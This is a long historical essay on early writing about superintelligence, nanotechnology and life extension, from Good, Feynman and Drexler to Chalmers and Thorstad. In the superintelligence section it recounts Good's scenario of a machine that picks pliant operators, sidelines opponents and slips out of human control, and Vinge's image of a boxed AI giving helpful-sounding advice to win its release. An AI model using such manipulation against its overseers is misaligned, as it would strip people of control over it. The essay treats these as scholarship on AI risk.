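# Superintelligence, nanotechnology and radical life extension: why scholars wrote about them early, and why the ideas lay dormant and returned

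## Three technologies described before they could be built

Scholars wrote about superintelligence, molecular manufacturing and radical life extension decades before anyone could attempt them. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Molecular manufacturing means using programmable, molecule-sized machines to build objects by placing molecules precisely. Radical life extension means lengthening human life well beyond its present maximum of about 120 years by slowing or repairing ageing.

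The best-known early texts date from the 1960s to the early 1980s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk in 1959 about working at the scale of atoms, and K. Eric Drexler (1981), then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a chemical way to do this in *Molecular engineering*. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger, who taught college physics in Michigan, argued for cryonics, the storage of people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Each idea received little attention for years before interest returned. Good's argument, for example, reached a new audience when the mathematician and novelist Vernor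 Vinge (1993) quoted it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

| Idea | First serious texts | Quiet years (approximate) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Good, 1959–1965 | 1970 to the early 1990s | From 1993, with Vinge's essay |
| Molecular manufacturing | Feynman, 1959; Drexler, 1981 | 1960s and 1970s; again after 2000 | Late 1980s and 1990s; again in the 2020s, through protein design |
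| Radical life extension | Ettinger, 1964, with forerunners from about 1900 | Mid-1960s to about 1990 | From the 1990s, as laboratories lengthened the lives of worms and mice |

Dormancy is a long period in which few people cite, fund or work on a published idea. A revival is a sustained rise in citations, funding or research after such a period. An enabling technology is the instrument, material or method without which nobody can build or test the idea. For example, many scientists did not suspect that robots might be feasible until electronic computers appeared, as Good (1959) mentioned in passing. Those computers had not yet done much that came close to thinking, but their speed and reliability at handling information were enough to shift opinion.

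The quiet years are easier to see in some rows of the table than in others. For superintelligence, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012) provides a rough count. It lists new arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe up to 1993. Between a 1970 paper by Good and Vinge's essay, the list has only four main entries, including a novel and another work by Good. This suggests a quiet period, though a list of new arguments is a poor substitute for a citation count.

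Interest in molecular manufacturing faded twice. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that it faded the second time because "nanotechnology" had come to mean research on ordinary fine-grained materials. He has a stake in this explanation, but the word's meaning did change.

Life extension fits the pattern least well. The historian Ilia Stambler, in *Introduction to "A History of Life-Extensionism in the Twentieth Century"*, traces much respectable medicine to people who wanted to make the old young. The study of hormones owed much to Eugen Steinach's "rejuvenation" operations of the 1910s and 1920s, and Alexander Bogdanov was also seeking rejuvenation when he founded the world's first institute for blood transfusion in 1926. Relevant research continued, but researchers stopped saying openly that they hoped to extend life. Stambler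 writes that many physicians and biomedical researchers still consider it bad taste to do so.

### What counts as academic writing

Writing counts as academic here if it argues from accepted science, gives enough sources and figures for a specialist to check the steps, and appeared where specialists would normally see it, such as in a journal, at a conference or in a university lecture. Requiring the writer to hold an academic post would prejudge the disputed question of whether scientists ignored these ideas because outsiders proposed them.

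I. J. Good was clearly a scholar. He held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and his 1965 paper grew out of talks at two scientific meetings. He was a statistician writing about brains, and he said that the work was speculative. He defended this by arguing that the share of speculation "needs to be highest in the early stages of any endeavor".

Drexler had a weak professional position, at a space systems laboratory, but his paper appeared in the chemistry section of the prestigious *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and member of the Academy, communicated it to the journal, which was then the usual way for a non-member to publish there.

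Ettinger passes only half the test. He reasoned from published work on freezing living tissue, which a specialist could check, but he held no research post and a commercial publisher sold his book to the general public. This report includes him as a borderline case because he is the clearest example of an outsider.

### The argument from existence proofs

These writers mostly start from an existence proof, something in nature that already does what the proposed technology would do. The human brain is a physical object that thinks, so physical objects can think. Living cells build complicated molecules to order. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, contains more than 50 different protein molecules, and Drexler pointed out that it can assemble itself in a test tube. Bowhead whales show that a mammal can live for about two centuries.

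The next step is to argue that people could improve on nature's example. Drexler considered the objection that organisms would already use better molecular machines if such machines were possible. He answered that the same reasoning would make bone a better structural material than graphite composite, and the wheel impossible or useless. Evolution can produce only what it can reach in small steps. In an endnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) similarly suggested that people are not much cleverer because the head may be about as large as it can be before its owner becomes top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

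The remaining question is whether any known physical law forbids the device. Drexler's treatment of errors is a good example. A machine that places molecules one at a time will sometimes misplace one, and in a large structure the mistakes add up. But the machine can also check its work. If it makes errors at a rate *e* and the check misses a fraction *f* of them, the final error rate is roughly *e* × *f*. If it misplaces one molecule in ten thousand and the check misses one mistake in ten thousand, about one placement in a hundred million ends up wrong. Drexler noted that some cells copy DNA with about one error in a hundred billion units, and no principle of physics prevents a device from telling a correct part from a faulty one.

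The matching step for ageing is much weaker, because it rests on the absence of a known barrier rather than a calculation. Stambler quotes Feynman's remark that biology had found nothing to indicate that death is inevitable.

Finally, these descriptions leave open how to build the technology. Good said he would offer no blueprint. Drexler sketched a path that used specially engineered proteins, but added that some other chain-like molecule would serve if proteins proved too difficult. A review by the funder Open Philanthropy reports that people who take Drexler's goal seriously still disagree about whether "soft" pathways, in which molecules such as DNA assemble themselves in solution, are more promising than "hard" ones, in which a microscope's tip moves single atoms into place.

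An argument of this kind is good at refuting a flat claim of impossibility. Brains are a counterexample to the claim that matter cannot think, and living cells are a counterexample to the claim that no machine can work at the scale of molecules. Critics must also be specific. According to Drexler, an opponent would have to maintain that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build a tougher second generation.

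The existence proof gives much weaker support to the full claims, because in each case it covers only part of the claim. The brain proves that human intelligence is possible, but superintelligence needs a further step. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the infant Newton for a little more. They could then educate that machine and ask it to design a larger successor. This is plausible, but no animal demonstrates it. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet that it does not.

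The gap is wider for molecular manufacturing. Cells work in warm water with soft, jostling parts, whereas Drexler's second generation of machines would have stiff parts and might run in near-vacuum or at extreme temperatures. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, objects that strong surface forces and Brownian motion, the constant random jiggling of very small things, could disrupt designs based on scaled-down mechanical engineering. He also sees a "huge gap" between present techniques and the goal. The existence of cells doesn't resolve his objection, because they work by quite different engineering. Likewise, the whale's lifespan shows that a mammal's body can last two hundred years if it grew as a whale's body, but not that a doctor could give a middle-aged person anything similar.

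The argument that a technology is possible does not establish when it will be built. Good guessed in 1962 that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he thought one "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, but that did not weaken his case that such a machine was possible. Drexler gave no year and warned twice in four pages against underestimating the time and effort needed. A book for general readers, available on the Foresight Institute's site, followed a decade later. Its chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* called the timetable unpredictable and asked whether the wait would be ten, fifty or a hundred years. Another chapter, *Looking Forward*, said scientists could have conceived and analysed the technology forty years earlier, though they could not have built it.

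The missing date matters for the history because someone deciding what to fund this year needs to know roughly when a technology might work, and a sound proof that it is possible doesn't establish that. Drexler himself wrote that interest falls as the expected wait grows.

### Haldane and Bernal

Working scientists were writing like this well before the 1960s. *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, began as a paper he read to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923. Haldane made it a rule to predict only practical advances that recent scientific work already foreshadowed. The most notorious was ectogenesis, the growing of babies outside the body. He described it in an essay by an imaginary undergraduate 150 years in the future, and traced it to real experiments: one biologist had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another, and a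 second had kept rabbit embryos growing in serum for some days. In the essay, the first such child is born in 1951, and society goes on to choose a few men and women to be the parents of the next generation, a eugenic scheme that Haldane meant to shock.

Some of his dates were too early and others too late. He predicted ectogenesis, or gestation outside the body, for 1951, but even the first child conceived outside the body was not born until 1978. He expected England to run on windmills in four hundred years, with hydrogen storing energy for calm days, but wind was supplying a large part of Britain's electricity within a hundred. He did better with physical limits. He said communication would improve until only the speed of light limited it, with a delay of about one twenty-fourth of a second between any two people on Earth, roughly the time light takes to cross the planet's diameter. But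 he also doubted, on thermodynamic grounds, that nuclear energy would ever be profitable. Such arguments depend on the physics known at the time, and fission was not discovered until 1938.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal (1929) went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. Bernal was a serious scientist, and at least three of his protégés won Nobel prizes, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray (2015) in *Worldly Devils*. His short book touches on all three technologies. It predicts materials made "to specifications of a molecular architecture". It describes people who, after sixty to 120 years of ordinary life, would have surgeons move their brains into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and mechanical limbs. They would then live three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. It also proposes wiring such brains together into compound minds that could outlast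 any member. Bernal called the account of the body a fable, but he tied it to laboratory work. He thought an experiment that kept a dog's brain alive was three-quarters of the way to doing the same with a human being. He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance".

Bernal also explained why forecasts of this type have no timetable. He argued that an observer can predict fairly well how a single field will develop, but not how fast, and that because fields affect one another, the uncertainty grows the further ahead one predicts. He left out discoveries that nobody had yet imagined, though he admitted that one of them might change the whole course of events. In a 1968 foreword, he named several that had been made since: atomic fission, the laser, the double helix and the electronic computer. He had written without the computer in mind, and his superhuman minds are all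 made of human brains. Five years before the foreword, Good had drafted a paper about building a superhuman mind from artificial parts.

Neither man was writing in obscurity. *Daedalus* went through nine American printings in fifteen months, and both books belonged to To-Day and To-Morrow, a popular series that, according to Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, ran to 110 volumes by more than a hundred writers. So a lack of readers cannot be the whole reason why such ideas lay dormant. Historians and participants have offered, in one form or another, four explanations:

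1. **Missing tools:** the ideas had to wait for enabling technologies and evidence, and they revived when these arrived.
2. **Professional exclusion:** scientists kept the ideas out because being associated with them, or with the people who promoted them, could damage a career.
3. **Organisers and patrons:** the ideas came back because particular people founded societies, wrote popular books and paid for research.
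4. **Hindsight:** the pattern is partly an illusion, because people remember the few old speculations that later mattered and forget the many that did not.

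## Early writing on machines more intelligent than people

J. D. Bernal had imagined superhuman minds made from human brains. Twenty years later, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build something more complicated than itself, a question that made an artificial superhuman mind easier to imagine. He wanted general principles for designing immensely complex machines that could work on problems in science and engineering. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he looked for those principles in biology. A factory is normally more complicated than its products because it has to hold both the plans and the tools. If every machine worked like that, each generation would be simpler than the last. But over long periods, simple organisms have had complex descendants.

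In a December 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, von Neumann described a "critical size" for automata, or self-operating machines. Automata below this size can produce only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can make others that are more complex and more capable. The lecture was not published until 1966, according to the bibliography of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, though a 1948 talk with a milder version of the idea appeared in print in 1951.

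Von Neumann was describing growth in complexity from one generation of machines to the next, which is not yet an intelligence explosion. His automata did not have to understand what they were building, and the quoted passage gives no reason to expect the growth to be quick.

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Alan Turing described ways in which computers might learn and improve their abilities. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The novelist Samuel Butler had predicted much the same in 1863 and had recommended destroying every machine. Butler argued from an analogy with evolution, whereas Turing could draw on a theory of computation and working computers. Turing expected machines to overtake people by learning, and in this passage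 he did not mention machines designing their successors.

### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described the machine itself as the designer. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the written version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Good noted drily that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, but still thought the work worth doing.

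Good described the intelligence explosion in one paragraph near the end. Once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989.

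He also expected the change to be abrupt, because he supposed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near a critical size. The world would then pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many, so he favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He was wrong about the critical size, since programs far short of human ability, such as chess players and translators, were useful for decades, and the transition has been much longer than he feared.

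Good's 1965 paper contains the version that later writers quote. Its argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

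The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often leave out this condition.

Step 3 follows from the definition, since a better designer than people should be able to improve on a machine that people built. That leaves two ways the argument could fail: engineers might never build the first ultraintelligent machine, or the improvements in step 4 might shrink to very little. Good did not discuss shrinking improvements, though he came close in a remark about cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable"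 that engineers who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two.

Good tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good used this figure as a unit and valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but admitted that the value might be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. He estimated that simulating every nerve cell in a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial cell. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

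### The theory of the brain in Good's paper

Good discussed the intelligence explosion in a few paragraphs of a paper more than fifty pages long. He wrote far more about the brain, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and its designers would need to know which features of the brain to copy.

He started from a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a word or a single conscious thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large set of nerve cells scattered through the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cells keep one another firing for about half a second. An active assembly damps down the rest of the cortex, so only one can dominate at a time.

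This leaves unclear how one thought leads to the next. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected part of an assembly. When fatigue breaks up an assembly, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These active subassemblies, together with current sensory input, determine which assembly fires next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

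Good's example was a man reciting the digits of pi. There are only ten digits, so the current digit alone cannot determine the next one. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he has memorised, the last six digits do determine the next, as 415926 leads to 5. Each digit's assembly has subassemblies that die away at different rates, so the mixture still active at any moment shows which digits came recently and in what order.

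Good estimated the size of an assembly of nerve cells by analogy with a punched-card filing system, in which each index term was a set of holes punched at random positions. The system distinguished the most documents when a card's terms together filled half the positions. With *m* terms on a card, each should therefore take up a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/*m*) of the positions. Good set *m* at 20, because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair. That gives 0.034, so each word would involve about a thirtieth of the nerve cells in the cortex, an estimate he called not much better than a guess.

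In Good's theory, meaning also reduced the number of links a brain or machine needed. Suppose that people can express each proposition in a hundred ways. A brain or machine that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for every pair of propositions it associated, while one that stored meanings would need only one. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings. He also concluded that its designers would not have to solve the philosophy of language first, because a neural network could learn meanings as a child does, through reward and correction.

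He also suggested that money and complexity could substitute for clever design, so that a carefully designed machine with a billion components might be no better than a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many. He made this remark in passing, but it has held up better than most of the brain theory, since much of the later progress in neural networks came from making them larger.

### The call for safeguards

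By 1970 Good was less inclined to rely on such a machine being docile. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within a few decades, and proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even a small chance of the machine coming soon was reason enough to do this, because the effects would be so large. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

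Good also explained why a power switch might not be enough of a safeguard. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Each step would look like ordinary advice, and the people following it would lose control without a fight over the switch. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

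No such association had appeared by 1980, and the first institutes for the purpose were founded in 2000 or later. AI researchers mostly ignored Good's writing on the subject, perhaps because it was so speculative. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that in 1982 Good suggested people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, which is hard to reconcile with his worry about the switch.

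### Solomonoff's equations and the four-year series

Good never said how fast the intelligence explosion would go. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, tried to calculate it in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined a time when there were as many machines with human ability working on computer science as human computer scientists, and asked what would happen to the price of computing.

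The price had been halving about every four years. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on new machines. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows as fast as money can buy machines.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. For a four-year halving time when *c* = 1, *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

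Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. The squared term makes growth faster than exponential, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over twenty-one.

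Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a simpler version from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the next takes six months. The infinite series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to four years.

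| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 times |
| 21st | 1 minute | 1 minute short of 4 years | about 2 million times |

The series stops being realistic by the last row, because the programs would have to design a new processor, manufacture it and move onto it within a minute to complete the twenty-first doubling. They might manage the design, but a faster designer does not speed up factories or experiments. If each new generation of processors also needed three months of manufacturing, the total time would no longer converge on four years, because every doubling would add at least three months. Speed would still grow about sixteenfold a year, much faster than it has historically,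 but it would never become infinite.

Physics sets further limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and a chip overheats if it draws too much power. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across. Economic limits may matter sooner, because new chip factories cost billions of dollars each and somebody has to decide to spend the money that Solomonoff's *R* represents.

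Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either. He wrote that when infinities turn up in science, they usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling steadily, because the fall had depended on new inventions, from the vacuum tube to the integrated circuit, and would need more that nobody had yet made. He thought a hundredfold increase in the scientific community was more likely. His worked example put the starting point forty years ahead, in 2025, and the hundredfold increase about eleven years after that. But the example covered only the cost of hardware. He allowed anything from one to fifty years for a general theory of problem-solving, which he considered the main bottleneck.

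### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name and a new argument for rapid change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" for the change that would follow, beyond which the old rules for predicting human affairs would fail. Von Neumann had used the same word in conversation in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant only very rapid ordinary progress. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

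Vinge based his argument for speed on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, which takes generations. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine able to run such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. The analogy works for thinking time, but like the four-year series, it leaves out the time that experiments take. A simulation is useful only if it matches the world, and checking that often requires a slow experiment.

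Vinge also extended Good's point about the power switch to a machine locked away from the outside world. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner could spend several years devising helpful-sounding advice that would lead to release, while only a few minutes passed for the masters.

### Chalmers's premises and diminishing returns

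David Chalmers is a philosopher of mind, and his 2010 paper was an attempt to make academics take Good's argument seriously. He laid it out so that an opponent would have to name the premise they rejected:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- **Extension:** if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow.
- **Amplification:** if that happens, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

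He allowed centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

For equivalence, Chalmers relied on two existence proofs, the brain and evolution. He argued that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate design should be able to do it faster. For extension, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can improve to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is not such a method, because improving it does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is copying a brain, because a more exact copy is still only as intelligent as the original. But people who build a learning program can usually improve the program or train it for longer.

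Good's step 4, amplification, relies on an unstated assumption that Chalmers identified and called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Each machine can design a better one in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion.

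(Readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity can substitute something narrower. Chalmers showed that the argument works for any ability that improves its own production, such as programming, but it then says nothing about other abilities unless they rise along with it.)

David Thorstad, another philosopher, attacks the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s American drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Engineers kept to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed far more people and money. Thorstad argues that using AI to do the research would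 not remove the problem, because easy ideas would be scarce whoever was looking for them.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence unconvincing. Chalmers had pointed out that a modest advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

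The best reply is that progress can still speed up if ideas get harder to find slowly enough, because a self-improving system also increases the number or quality of researchers. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, it will take three-quarters of the time, and progress will speed up. If it needs three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. In some economic models, automated research still compresses many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

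Moore's law may even support the case that the feedback would accelerate. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed rose eighteenfold over that period, or only about 15 per cent for each doubling, which is far less than the twofold rise at which the feedback would stop accelerating.

Thorstad has a better answer to this than the fishing pond. He argues that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence, and cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If the same holds for research, doubling computing power would much less than double useful research effort, and the calculation could give the opposite result. He also argues from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process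 becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

Thorstad's objection does not refute the amplification premise, but it shows that Good's definition cannot settle whether the premise holds. That depends on how much research a given improvement in AI adds and how much the next improvement requires, both of which have to be measured. Chalmers's argument requires the ratio between them to stay favourable for only a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, but nobody has yet shown that it would last that long.

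### How the claims stand in 2026

The dates Good predicted have passed, and no machine yet far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. His theory of the brain also failed as a guide to building one. Engineers got large neural networks to work through deep learning, which adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce errors. They used neither subassemblies nor the tiny radio transmitters that Good had thought might link the artificial cells. But he correctly expected the broad design to be a very large neural network that worked in parallel and learned language from experience.

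The period in which Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence ends in four years. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The claim about self-improvement is harder to judge. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis found "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had devised every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025. He also argued that progress was getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test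 of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

The point about who did the inventing is a good one. The test scores are weak evidence, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent and the best models were getting close, so the gains had to shrink. Good's argument was about what would happen after someone built the machine that is supposed to start an intelligence explosion. Nobody has built it yet, so the lack of an explosion doesn't count for much against his argument. It counts more against people who expected weaker systems to start one.

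METR tracks a measure with no fixed maximum, a model's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025, and METR then estimated that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

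In Solomonoff's equations, an explosion happens only if research done by AI keeps shortening the doubling time, so fast improvement alone is not enough. As El Louadi pointed out, companies have been spending far more on computing and data, and that could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

In its forecasting study, METR wrote that if recent trends continue, AI agents may in less than a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Such agents could do the work of improving machines, as Good's argument requires. Thorstad's bottleneck would still apply. If agents did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research overall would go only twice as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, agents would have to do 99 per cent of the work.

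## Early writing on building with single atoms

A year after Good described the intelligence explosion at IBM, Richard Feynman spoke to the American Physical Society about making things very small. In the talk, transcribed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), he asked what people could write and build if the laws of physics were the only limit. Toumey's *Apostolic Succession* (2005) includes the recollection of one listener, who thought most of the audience had taken the talk as a joke.

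### Feynman's talk

Feynman began by asking whether all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. He calculated as follows:

1. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across. Enlarged 25,000 times, it would be 130 feet across and have about the same area as all the pages of the encyclopaedia.
2. The text therefore has to shrink 25,000 times.
3. The finest dot that the eye can make out in a printed picture is about 1/120 of an inch across. After shrinking, it would be about 8 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, or 32 atoms of an ordinary metal.
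4. A dot of that size covers about 1,000 atoms, so a printer could still vary its size as the picture required.

Storing text as a code would take far less space than printing it in tiny letters. Feynman estimated that all the world's books, some 24 million volumes, held 10^15 bits of information, and he allowed 100 atoms for each bit. The total of 10^17 atoms would form a cube with about 460,000 atoms along each edge. At a quarter of a nanometre per atom, the cube would be just over a tenth of a millimetre wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He cited DNA as proof that such dense storage was possible, since it stores the plan of a whole animal at about 50 atoms per bit.

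Reading such a cube would require an electron microscope a hundred times better than those of 1959. Theorists had proved that lenses with steady, symmetrical fields could not achieve this, and Feynman asked why the fields had to be symmetrical. In the late 1990s engineers corrected the lenses with asymmetrical fields, and electron microscopes now show single atoms.

Feynman proposed using machines to build slightly smaller ones. Workers in nuclear plants already handled radioactive material with mechanical hands that copied the movements of their own. He suggested making a set of these hands at a quarter of normal size, using them to make quarter-size tools, and using those to make hands at a sixteenth of normal size. After six rounds, the hands and tools would be about 1/4,000 of normal size. If each set of hands made ten more, the sixth round would yield a million tiny lathes. A billion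 lathes of that size would need less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

This is difficult because errors don't shrink along with the machines. If a machine were thousands of times smaller, a loose joint that hardly matters at full size would make it shake uselessly. Workers would have to stop at each smaller size to make their tools more accurate, for example by rubbing three rough plates together in pairs until all three were flat. Feynman called this "a very long and very difficult program". He also warned that small parts would stick together, so a nut would be hard to get off its bolt and would not fall once it was off.

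Feynman finally asked whether people could arrange single atoms as they liked. He saw nothing in physics against it, as long as the arrangement was chemically stable, and thought a physicist might one day make any substance by putting the atoms where a chemist said. But he gave no method for doing this. A lathe cuts away clumps of atoms, so even a tiny one can't put a single atom in a chosen place, and at some point chemical methods have to replace machines that build smaller machines.

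In his talk, Feynman offered $1,000 for a working motor a 64th of an inch on each side and another $1,000 for a page of text shrunk 25,000 times. An engineer won the first prize within a year using ordinary tools, and a Stanford student won the second in 1985 with an electron beam, both without having to place individual atoms. The talk also covered computers and surgery, and Richard Jones argues in *Was Feynman the founder of nanotechnology?* that it supports a single vision of the field only if read very selectively.

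### Drexler's proteins

In his 1981 paper, Drexler proposed building upwards from molecules, as cells do, instead of miniaturising. He argued that miniaturisation handles atoms in bulk, and that the graininess of matter makes parts irregular as they get smaller. An engineer who borrowed the cell's tools would start below the size at which miniaturisation fails. Bacteria could make proteins to order, and the proteins would then assemble themselves into larger structures because their surfaces fitted together.

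The obvious objection was that nobody knew how to design a protein. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In 1981, chemists could not predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Drexler replied that designing a protein was easier than predicting how a given chain would fold.

Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not a chemist can predict how they fold. Mutations that make a protein less stable can therefore build up until the protein only just holds its shape. But a designer can choose a sequence that makes the protein much more stable than it needs to be, with each part of the chain strongly favouring the intended fold.

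The other reason is that designers have a lot of choice. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be 10^600 to choose from. This helps only a designer who has rules for where to look, because someone trying sequences at random would never find one of them. Drexler suggested some rules, such as placing electric charges and water-repelling groups where they would hold the fold together.

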